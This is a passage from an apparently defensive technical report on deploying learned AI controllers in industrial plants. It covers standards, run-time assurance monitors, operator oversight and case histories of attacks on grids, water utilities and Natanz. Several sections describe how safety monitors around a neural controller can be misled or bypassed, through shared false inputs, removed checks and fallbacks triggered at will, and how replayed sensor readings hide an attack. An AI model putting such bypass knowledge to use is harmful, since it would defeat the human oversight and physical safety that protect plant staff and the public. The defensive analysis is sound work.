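The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 takes a broader view of the risks. Seven other agencies co-wrote it, including the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The voluntary guidance covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and sets out four principles for owners and operators.

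The first principle is to understand AI and its particular risks. These include false alarms that distract operators or cause needless shutdowns, and the loss of manual skills that staff will need if the AI fails. The agencies want staff to practise checking a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

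The second principle is to consider whether a plant needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job. In a fictional example about a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, the owner sets targets in advance, such as a 25% cut in downtime, and limits, such as using no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth to collect data. Owners should also find out where a supplier keeps the plant's data, because network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years, and even short-lived readings can persist inside a model trained on them.

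Much of the advice under this principle concerns contracts. Suppliers should disclose which products contain AI and where they host the models, and should tell customers if they discover that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection and should retain the ability to turn off its AI features.

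The third principle is governance and testing. Owners should assign responsibilities among managers, engineers, security teams and suppliers, and audit the system regularly. They should test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. They should also set thresholds at which the plant switches to non-AI systems, for instance when a model's performance drops too low. The guidance leaves the values to the owner, which is reasonable because plants differ so much. But choosing them is hard, because a threshold on average performance could miss a rare, dangerous command.

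The fourth principle is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should keep an inventory of AI components and log their inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from that of any ordinary user or machine. They should monitor for drift as well as intrusion. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and incident plans should cover both attacks on it and failures without an attacker, which a list of threats would not include.

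Two of the recommendations affect where a learned controller can be placed. The agencies prefer architectures that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI persistent inbound access. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

An outward-only flow suits monitoring and advisory models. An advisory model in the cloud can receive the tank's readings and display a suggested setpoint on a separate screen, and an operator can enter the setpoint by hand. A model outside the plant that changes the setpoint itself needs an inward path, as Google's cloud-based cooling system did. Running the model inside the plant's zone instead removes the constant stream of commands from outside, but the owner still has to bring in updates.

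Khan recommends one-way devices or brokered connections that let a model's recommendations flow into the plant without exposing critical control networks. A one-way device pointing inward would stop an intruder from using that connection to take data out or receive replies, but it would not block bad recommendations.

According to the guidance, current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to deployment in IT environments. This doesn't directly contradict Reynolds, who was talking about an OT standard. Together, the two statements describe a gap, because IEC 62443 was written for plants, not for learned models, and the AI standards mostly don't cover plants. For now, the agencies refer owners to three documents on securing AI published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

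### AI in the standard itself

Standards bodies have begun to address the gap. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, lists seven recent publications in the IEC 62443 series and eleven parts in progress, none with AI in its title. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, but the presentation gives personal opinions. The committee has an ad hoc group on AI in industrial automation, and another working group is preparing standards for industrial software agents.

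A joint group is drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a three-part standard on AI and functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Belliardi considers cyber security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent and further behind. One reason is that existing practice relies on engineers being able to reproduce an incident and patch the faulty component. With a learned model, they may be unable to reproduce the incident and may have to retrain the whole model to fix the fault.

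The addition closest to learned controllers is IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (December 2025), a specification for the industrial internet of things (plant devices with their own network connections). It states that much of the series predates such devices. A single device may now combine functions that used to belong in different zones, and a cloud service may take over functions that one device used to perform. The specification covers risk assessment, how these changes affect zone boundaries and safety-related zones, and contracts with cloud providers. All of this applies to a cloud-based learned controller, but none of it deals specifically with how a model learns or fails.

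The IEC draft amendment of March 2026 would align the requirements for components with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and add a detailed method for evaluating products. AI appears in neither its table of contents nor its long list of abbreviations. The amendment would also redefine a security level as a set of measures that supports "a degree of risk reduction", without reference to an attacker's capability.

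### Zoning in practice

Reynolds's claim applies only to companies that follow the standard, and following it is difficult even for specialists. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF with partners including the oil company Aker BP, argues that the architecture and implementation of zones, and especially of conduits, need more detailed discussion. It gives principles for building conduits and a flow chart for connecting zones whose security levels may differ. An earlier conference version, *Implementation of Zones and Conduits in Industrial Control and Automation Systems* (2025), had the same aims.

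Connecting zones with different security levels is a practical problem for learned controllers. A developer's network, with its many software tools and internet connections, may have a much lower security level than the control zone that will run the finished model. The owner has to decide what checks a model must pass before it enters the control zone. Medam and Quinelato, citing Jaatun and colleagues, describe the existing guidance on conduits as thin.

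Such details may not matter yet at many plants. Katulić, Sumina and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, held three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian companies that install and maintain control systems. The participants said most of the systems they work with have little or no technical protection. Some have flat networks, with no internal divisions, even where the equipment is spread over several places. Firewalls were the most common measure, but several participants said owners often don't configure their security measures properly.

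Cost and unclear responsibility seem to explain much of this. Participants said that owners often leave security out of the budget, even for new plants, and that maintenance contracts rarely specify who should monitor for intrusions or respond to them. They described pharmaceutical companies and parts of the energy sector as more aware of the problem, and the water and wastewater sector as the least aware. One participant recalled an owner who disguised the cost of replacing ransomware-infected equipment as the price of 100 metres of cable. If others do the same, public records of incidents will be incomplete.

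Katulić and colleagues present these as participants' accounts, not measurements of how common each problem is. The sample is small, and companies that sell security work may have an interest in describing their clients as poorly protected. But the participants see many plants from the inside, and all of their companies also work abroad. If their description is accurate, an owner who adds a learned controller to one of these flat networks puts the model, its supplier's remote connection and the PLC within reach of anyone who gets in at any point.

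## Safety systems, fallback controllers and operators

An approved learned controller can send a setpoint that is permitted but wrong, and a firewall will not stop it. The plant then depends on barriers closer to the equipment, such as an automatic trip, a monitor that can switch to simpler control, or an operator who notices in time. These barriers help only if the cause of the wrong setpoint has not disabled them too.

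### Safety integrity levels

A safety instrumented system carries out safety functions, such as the trip that closes the tank's shut-off valve at two and a half metres. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants, as *AI at work* (2021) explains.

Both standards grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means that it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level makes failure ten times rarer. The frequency of overflows is then roughly

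F = D × P,

where D is how often the water reaches the trip level and P is the probability that the trip fails. Suppose the trip fails once in 200 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the old control logic let the water reach the trip level once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 2,000 years. A learned controller that lets it happen once a year would raise this to once in 200 years, although nobody has touched the safety system.

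Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that ordinary control fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. For a learned controller, even that rate is hard to support with evidence. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the four trouble-free years reported at Yokkaichi rule out only rates higher than about one failure in 16 months, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in 11 years at the same confidence would take about 34 years without a failure, and drift would make the early years poor evidence of the later failure rate.

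A SIL also covers only accidental failures. In *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024) give the usual definitions of risk in each field. Functional safety risk combines the probability of injury with its severity, while cyber security risk is the expected loss from a threat that exploits a weakness. No formula converts a SIL into a security level, so a SIL 3 trip could be in a zone that achieves only security level 1. Malm and colleagues conclude that safety and security specialists need to work together mainly when identifying risks and choosing how to treat them.

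### Independence

One stuck sensor can defeat both the learned controller and the trip if they share it. IEC 61508 therefore requires the control system to be separate from the safety system if designers want to treat the control system as having no safety role. Under IEC 61511, a sensor in a safety function must not also serve ordinary control if its failure in the control role would create the need for that function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

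The exception leaves room for judgement, and a learned controller gives owners a new reason to use it, because the controller's developers may want the safety system's readings as extra inputs or training data. Copying those readings out leaves the trip independent only if the connection carries no traffic back to the safety system.

### Classifying AI by its role

IEC 61508 long offered little guidance on using AI. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, found no usable information on AI in the standard and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), was meant to provide that guidance. It notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around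 AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. Its usage levels describe how the AI could affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety system | A model decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Works within a safety system without making such decisions | A model checks the trip's sensor for faults |
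| B1 and B2 | Helps to develop a safety system | A model drafts the trip's logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller makes the trip act more often |
| D | Is outside it and cannot affect it, because of segregation and limits on behaviour | A model suggests setpoints on a separate screen |

The other scale is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A deep neural network that controls a plant would normally be in class II or III.

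*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a model that predicts where leaked hydrogen will spread and displays the result to operators. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the model. The study puts the model at level D, where existing risk-reduction measures are enough and developers may keep updating the model. This is reasonable as long as nobody counts the operators as a safety barrier. If the plant relies on them to clear the area before the shutdown acts, a falsely reassuring prediction weakens that barrier, and level C would be a better fit.

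KAN criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. The usage levels don't reflect how dangerous the whole system is, so a model in a reactor's trip and one in a small pump's trip could both be A1. The technology classes depend on whether a system can meet standards that don't address AI, not on the features of the technology. The published version kept both scales, and the second criticism is hard to answer. A class III label shows that no accepted method exists, but not what makes the model hard to assure. KAN considered TR 5469's discussion of specific properties, such as the complexity of deep learning, a better basis for judging risk.

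At level A1, the model itself needs a failure rate. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that designers must give the model a share of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. They can't find the model's rate by counting errors, because some errors matter far more than others. TR 5469 adds that continued learning undermines the evidence, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

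According to Belliardi, all three parts of ISO/IEC 22440, the technical specification that will succeed TR 5469, were still in progress in May 2026, as was a third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification also covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Until the specification is published, designers have TR 5469's advice but no requirements to meet.

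### Run-time assurance

A safety instrumented system usually stops the process, which is expensive. Run-time assurance is a four-step method intended to correct the learned controller before a trip becomes necessary.

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as opening the inlet valve to 80%.
2. A monitor uses current measurements and a simple model of the plant to predict whether the action would keep the process within safe limits.
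3. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor alters it or gives control to a fallback controller.
4. The learned controller resumes when the monitor's conditions for a return are met.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) distinguish several designs in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. A filter makes small changes to the proposed action. A switch replaces it with a planned safe action, and a latched design keeps the replacement active until the process meets set criteria. The Darmstadt heating trial used a form of switching, with the old rules as the fallback.

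A monitor can't simply compare the current depth with the limit. If the water is just below two and a half metres and rising fast, the valve may not close in time. One solution is to limit how fast the process may approach the boundary. Let h be the remaining margin, here 2.5 metres minus the depth. The filter chooses the action u closest to the proposed action u₀, by minimising

‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

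where α(h) is zero at the boundary and grows with the margin. If α(h) is 0.1h per minute, the water may rise by 5 centimetres a minute at a depth of 2 metres, by 1 centimetre a minute at 2.4 metres, and not at all at 2.5.

The guarantee depends on the depth reading and on the plant model that predicts dh/dt. It also requires that a safe action exists in every state the filter permits. If the inlet valve takes a minute to close, the model must include that delay. A fallback PID loop that has been idle can jolt the valve when it takes over, because its accumulated-error term no longer matches the plant. Engineers therefore make the idle loop track the learned controller's output.

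### Requirements for a neural autopilot

Hobbs and colleagues, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several partners, applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a human-piloted one. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the test range. If the aircraft exceeds limits such as its angle of attack, a separate monitor returns control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time.

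The team listed five kinds of loss and six hazards, then looked for unsafe signals between the parts. The resulting requirements carry over fairly easily to the tank.

| Requirement for the aircraft | Counterpart on the tank |
|---|---|
| The filter corrects commands that would break minimum separation or leave the range | It corrects valve commands that would overfill the tank |
| Its corrections stay within the limits of the airframe and the pilot | Closing the valve must not cause a damaging pressure surge |
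| It acts only when necessary | It doesn't keep interrupting normal refilling |
| If it fails, it sends an error signal that gives the pilot control | A failed monitor triggers the fallback and an alarm |
| Sender and receiver both check position reports for plausibility | The sensor and the monitor both check the depth reading |
| The aircraft starts each test far enough from every boundary | Nobody switches on the learned controller when the tank is nearly full |

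These requirements concern signals around the network, so the team could write them without interpreting its weights. The analysis also showed that the first diagram lacked necessary feedback, such as a way for the crew to see the network's status.

The evidence comes from a design on paper. Hobbs and colleagues left open how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or block a safe one, and how large a margin it needs before the second monitor ends the test. They listed an intruder taking control of the aircraft among 14 common causes of hazards, but assumed an environment with no adversaries. The requirements therefore don't show how the design would handle deliberately false position reports.

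### What the barriers share

The filter is supposed to be completely independent of the neural network, but the control diagram shows the network, the filter, the second monitor and the crew all receiving the same position reports. A wrong report about the lead aircraft could therefore mislead both the network and the filter. The safety pilot can still look out of the window, but a control-room operator usually can't see directly inside a reactor.

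Barriers that look separate on a drawing may also share a network, as in the spillway-gate example. Staff may also use the same workstation to program the PLC and the safety logic. In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders reached a plant's safety controllers through an engineering workstation.

People and assumptions are harder to separate than hardware. A technician with a faulty reference gauge can miscalibrate both depth sensors. A developer may use one simulator to train the learned controller and to set the monitor's limits, so an error in the simulated inlet flow would make the controller too aggressive and the monitor too permissive. A second computer would not fix this. A team could instead derive the monitor's limits from measurements on the real tank, and use a float switch for the trip if the main sensor measures pressure.

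Some barriers need no measurement or software. An overflow pipe of adequate size keeps the water below the rim whatever the depth readings are, although it can block and the overflow needs somewhere to drain. TR 5469 notes that IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design of this kind first, then protective devices, then instructions to users. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining run-time assurance with hardware safeguards in robots and vehicles, and analysing cyber and physical dependencies together. The advice also suits process plants, although the survey doesn't cover them.

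### When a protective response creates an opening

Even a well-designed protective response can help an attacker if it changes what the attacker can reach. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) modelled the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant with its network, 32 possible faults and about 190 automatic or procedural barriers. Planning software then searched for any sequence of events that led from an intruder in the office network to a ruptured reactor.

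The software found such a sequence only when the team extended the model beyond the initial faults to include the prescribed safety responses. After a suspected sensor failure, staff were supposed to run a check that temporarily connected equipment normally kept offline, which gave the intruder a new route to the control logic. The team confirmed the sequence on a test bench. Isolating the equipment during the check closed the route.

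In the model, skipping the check also prevented the attack, but on a real plant it would leave a faulty sensor undiagnosed. More generally, the analysis should examine what each response connects, enables or switches off. For a learned controller, these responses would include a supplier's emergency support session, a return to an older model, and the switch to a fallback. An attacker who can trigger that switch at will can control when the plant runs on the fallback.

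The result's final steps include failures of pressure relief and protection, so it doesn't show that an independent safety system would fail in this way. The model contained no learned controller, and it treated each barrier as either working or not working. The search took 0.8 seconds, so repeated checks are practical, but engineers would first have to describe their own plant's faults and procedures accurately.

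### The operator as a barrier

Operators can do things that a trip can't, such as phoning the fire service to ask why the tank is emptying, but they count as a barrier only if they have time to act. Suppose an alarm sounds at 2.2 metres and the trip acts at 2.5. The operator has 30 minutes to prevent the trip if the water rises 1 centimetre a minute, but only three if it rises 10. Someone who needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act will succeed only in the slower case. The compressor in Khan and Madnick's chiller study could destroy itself within minutes, so an automatic device has to protect it.

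People can also learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a learned controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous decisions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would raise three or four true alarms a year and about 350 false ones, so an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time.

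Outsiders have difficulty judging how much operators trust a learned controller, as the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest. An operator who stops the controller after every surprise loses much of its benefit, but one who has watched many surprises end well has less reason to step in when a move is wrong. A separate measurement helps because it lets the operator rely on evidence about the plant rather than a feeling about the model. If a false reading reaches both the controller and the display, however, the controller's action looks sensible to the operator even when it is wrong.

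Manual skill fades when people stop using it. Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them to handle its failures, which demand more skill. A new employee at Yokkaichi may never have adjusted the column's two valves by hand for a full shift. The US and Australian guidance recognises this loss of skill as a risk. Regular periods under manual or conventional control are one remedy. The Trane trials alternated controllers every day to measure savings, but this also kept the old controller in use and would have quickly exposed any fault in it.

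Hobbs and colleagues expect pilots or ground crew to detect any conditions the designers did not foresee, much as many plants expect of their operators. Yet their list of common causes includes a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or disoriented. A plant that relies on its operators in this way should test them as it would test a trip, using realistic faults and timing their responses.

### Rules that join safety and security

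The second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report from ISA's process-safety committee, gives guidance on cyber security throughout that system's life. The report is not a law or a certification scheme. It addresses the safety system, so an owner who follows it still has to assess the learned controller separately.

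IEC is also preparing TS 63069, a joint framework for safety and security. Belliardi calls the work "a challenge by itself". An automation system "cannot be deemed to be safe if it is not also secure", according to a draft edition of IEC 62443's overview that Belliardi quotes.

A European draft standard for machinery, prEN 50742, grades protection by the harm tampering could cause. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) describes its safety-related security levels. Level 0 needs no specific measures, because the function is isolated or tampering with it would not affect safety. Level 1 covers accidental or low-effort interference, and level 3 covers sophisticated attackers. The draft also considers a level 4 for very exposed systems whose failure would be critical.

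Beuster and colleagues measured the overhead of such protection on a test network running from a wireless sensor to a PLC. Computing the security codes added only 0.36 milliseconds at the sensor link. The longer messages had a larger effect, reducing the capacity of a radio track from eight ordinary devices to four with safety checks and two with authentication as well. A plant might respond by installing fewer sensors, which would remove some of the independent measurements that its safety depends on.

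The choice of network also involved a trade-off between average and worst-case delay. At the highest protection level tested, messages took 5 milliseconds on average and 77 at worst over Wi-Fi, compared with 31 and 59 over a private 5G network. A safety system that stops a machine when a message is late has to allow for the longest normal delay, so 5G was the better choice despite its slower average. The test ran in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic, and delays in a factory could differ.

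The Machinery Regulation is one of three EU laws that apply to parts of this problem. It requires that connections to a machine not lead to a hazardous situation, and prEN 50742 supplies technical detail for that requirement. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It will cover a pump or compressor sold as a machine more clearly than a control loop that an owner assembles on site.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Beuster and colleagues point out that the act doesn't explicitly address how cyber threats interact with functional safety.

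The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering both weaknesses of a learned controller. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, to resist poisoned data and manipulated inputs, and to be overseen by people who can override or stop them. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include chemical production, so a learned controller on a distillation column could be left out even if its failure would be more dangerous than the tank controller's.

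As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to systems on the list and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Owners therefore can't rely on the dates in the 2024 text when they write a supplier's obligations into a contract.

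## Attacks on grids, water systems and process plants

Since 2010, attackers have disrupted working power grids, water systems and process plants in several countries. In most of the well-documented cases, they took over the ordinary controls or locked staff out of them, and staff restored service by hand or from backups. The evidence varies in quality. Plant staff have mistaken attacks for equipment faults, and one well-known incident reported as an attack may have been an employee's mistake.

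### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, counts 2015 as the start of a series of Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's grids. The intruders had spent months in the companies' office networks and reached the computers operators use to control substations. They opened breakers at about 30 substations with the same commands an operator would use, so a network rule that checked only the sender and the type of command would have allowed those commands.

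Staff at one company watched the cursor move across their screen and could not take back control. The attackers also disabled equipment that relayed commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls, which made it harder for customers to report outages. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies worked with reduced automation for months.

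On 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour. This time software sent the breaker commands automatically, and staff again restored supply by switching equipment manually. In a 2019 analysis, Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued that the outage was only the first stage of the plan. The software also tried to disable relays that protect the lines from electrical faults. If that had worked, operators hurrying to restore power without this protection might have damaged the equipment. Slowik inferred this aim from the software, and nobody has confirmed it. If he is right, the attackers were counting on operators to restore power quickly, as they normally would.

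Another attack opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation in October 2022, around the time of Russian missile strikes. The security company Mandiant described it 13 months later without saying where it happened or how many people lost power.

### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, almost exactly ten years after the first attack on Ukraine's grid, an attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost 500,000 customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team. It compares the attacks to arson.

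At each farm, the attacker gained administrator control of a device that handled remote access and also separated the site's internal networks, which gave access to every zone behind it. The attacker then disabled the controllers that pass measurements and commands between the farm and the regional grid operator. The operator lost remote control of the farms, but they kept generating because generation did not depend on the link. If the farms had been designed to shut down when they lost contact, Poland would have lost their output.

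In two cases the attacker also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska notes that the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

Some of the controllers could verify that new firmware came from the manufacturer, but no owner had turned this check on. The check also had a known flaw that might have let the attacker bypass it. An owner who relies on a similar check to keep altered models out of a plant should confirm that it is active and up to date.

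At the large heating plant, the attacker had access to privileged accounts and had stolen information about operations. Suspicious activity went back to March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker was behind all of it. On 29 December the attacker tried to erase data on computers across the plant's network, but security software on the computers detected and blocked the attempt.

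A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a "blackout" for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That number matches the plant's heating customers, so they were more likely at risk of losing heat than electricity. Losing heat would have been dangerous in one of the coldest European winters in more than a decade. The attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

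### An attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

The same morning, a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use stopped at a smaller Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed they had made an error and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, shows that it was an attack. The agency had investigated the report because it knew what else had happened that day.

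The attacker had stopped the PLCs and set passwords that prevented operators from restarting them. From about 7:30, staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control logic from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the attacker stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs for more than two and a half hours. If staff had suspected an attack, they would have had good reason to cut outside connections before starting repairs.

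The reset also erased the PLCs' logs. The attacker had damaged the device used to gain entry, and the laboratory recovered nothing from it. Investigators worked backwards from the effects for more than three months. The Record reports that they could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset.

The attacker reached the heating plant from a compromised wind farm through a private mobile data network that a grid operator uses to communicate with energy sites. The two sites had no other connection, but a configuration error let any device on this network contact any other. The plant's own firewall withstood several login attempts, but the attacker already had access to the network behind it.

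The grid operator's security rule for its link to the farm required traffic to the farm's controller to pass through a serial connection, and the farm complied. But no rule covered the management interface of the router that provided the connection, and the attacker could reach that interface from the farm's network. A team drawing the conduits for a learned controller could make the same omission if it recorded the path for readings and setpoints but not the path for maintaining the equipment that carries them.

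FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) recommends private mobile networks to water utilities as one way of isolating their controllers. Nine days later, CERT Polska advised owners to treat a private mobile network as untrusted and to prevent the devices on it from contacting each other. The US recommendation is sound only if the utility also makes sure that the private network isolates the devices on it.

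### Water systems in the United States

The American warning followed months of attacks on PLCs that were directly reachable from the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes a campaign that began by March 2026 and affected water, energy and local government sites. The agencies attribute it to a group affiliated with Iran, with which the United States had been at war since 28 February. A related group had compromised at least 75 devices in an earlier campaign that began in November 2023.

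In the 2026 campaign, attackers altered or deleted PLC logic and manipulated the data on operators' displays. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the downstream equipment working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

That kind of change matters for any plant where conventional software checks a learned controller's output, as it did in Google's data centres and the Trane trials. An attacker who removes such a check doesn't need to alter the model, because the model's next bad setpoint, whatever its cause, will reach the equipment.

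A larger wave of attacks hit water systems in late July. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses on exposed PLCs, which locked operators out and disconnected the devices. CISA (2026) reports boil-water notices and sustained manual operation as a result. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI and EPA, including flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. At least one organisation found that its PLC logic differed from the intended logic at several sites.

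The lockouts were easier to notice than altered logic or displays. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700, staff arrived on a Monday morning to find a pump not working. The attackers had shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, the mayor said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). In McLaughlin's slightly different account, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

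The town's water tower supplied residents in the meantime. It usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, so the staff had about 30 times as long as they needed. Stored water protects customers regardless of what the PLCs are doing, as an overflow pipe protects a tank, but few process plants have a buffer that lasts as long.

In Plymouth, Minnesota, staff disconnected PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran the sites manually. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* (2026) reports that utilities in all the Minnesota communities it names kept running through manual operation. In Clayton County, Georgia, however, a pump station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

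The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended on what each PLC did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. The agencies advise utilities to practise manual operation and to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. Engineers can compare PLC logic line by line with a trusted version, but they can't read a neural network's weights that way. An owner would therefore need a trusted copy of the model and a test that the backup matches it exactly.

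The agencies also noticed that outside companies had provided several victims with similar network setups, which could let an attacker repeat one success at many sites. A supplier that installs the same learned controller and remote connection at dozens of utilities would recreate this problem.

On 19 August, NSA (2026) announced that attackers had used AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to prepare attacks on Siemens PLCs in the United States.

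### Counting the water attacks

CISA first quantified the July activity in guidance published on 21 August, reporting malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). A system is not necessarily a whole utility, although SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) uses "utilities" in its title. An attacker can also target a system without disrupting it.

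The same article reports CISA's view that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, and describes them as largely attempts to explore systems and gain access. This view is hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices in CISA's own July bulletin, or with the flooding that utilities reported to the FBI. CISA may have meant long or widespread loss of service, but a hazard analysis counts a flooded site as a loss even if the rest of the state has water.

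The two sets of attacks are also easy to confuse. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) lists disabled alarms and shutdown processes among the effects of the July attacks, but the agencies had already described those effects on 22 July, before the late-July wave, as part of the campaign that began by March. Responsibility for the later wave was also less certain. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible, but according to Paganini, officials had still made no formal attribution in late August.

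### The disputed case of Oldsmar

Before 2026, people cited the incident at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, more often than any other water attack, but it may not have been an attack. In February 2021, the local sheriff announced that an intruder had entered the plant's control system through remote-access software. The setpoint for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, had jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor moving, noticed the new value and changed it back within minutes. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change before then.

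Federal agencies issued a warning within days, and the case became a standard example of an attack on drinking water. Two years later, the former city manager called it a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The public evidence, including these two statements, doesn't establish the cause.

Officials in Florida treated the Oldsmar incident as an attack, though it may have been an employee's mistake. The smaller Polish heating plant made the opposite error and took an attack for a mistake. Estimates of how often attackers succeed will contain both kinds of error if they are based on incident counts. At Oldsmar, a PLC that rejected any setpoint above a safe maximum would have blocked the entry of 11,100, whether it came from an intruder or a careless employee.

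### False readings at Natanz

The clearest case of false readings is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It reached the plant's isolated network on removable media and infected computers that engineers used to program PLCs. One version let pressure build up in groups of centrifuges, and a later one changed their rotation speed.

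Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains how the pressure attack stayed hidden. The software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves. The plant's legitimate program kept running on the PLC, but it received the false readings and its commands had no effect. This program was part of the system that protected the centrifuges, so neither that system nor the operators received the real readings during the attack.

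Simone and colleagues' equation for the desalination plant can describe the recording. Set f₁ to 0 and f₂ to 1, so that nothing adds to the reading or rescales it. That leaves

y′(t) = y(t + f₃(t)),

where f₃ always points back to some moment in the 21 seconds that the software recorded. Every value of y′ is then a true reading from the wrong time.

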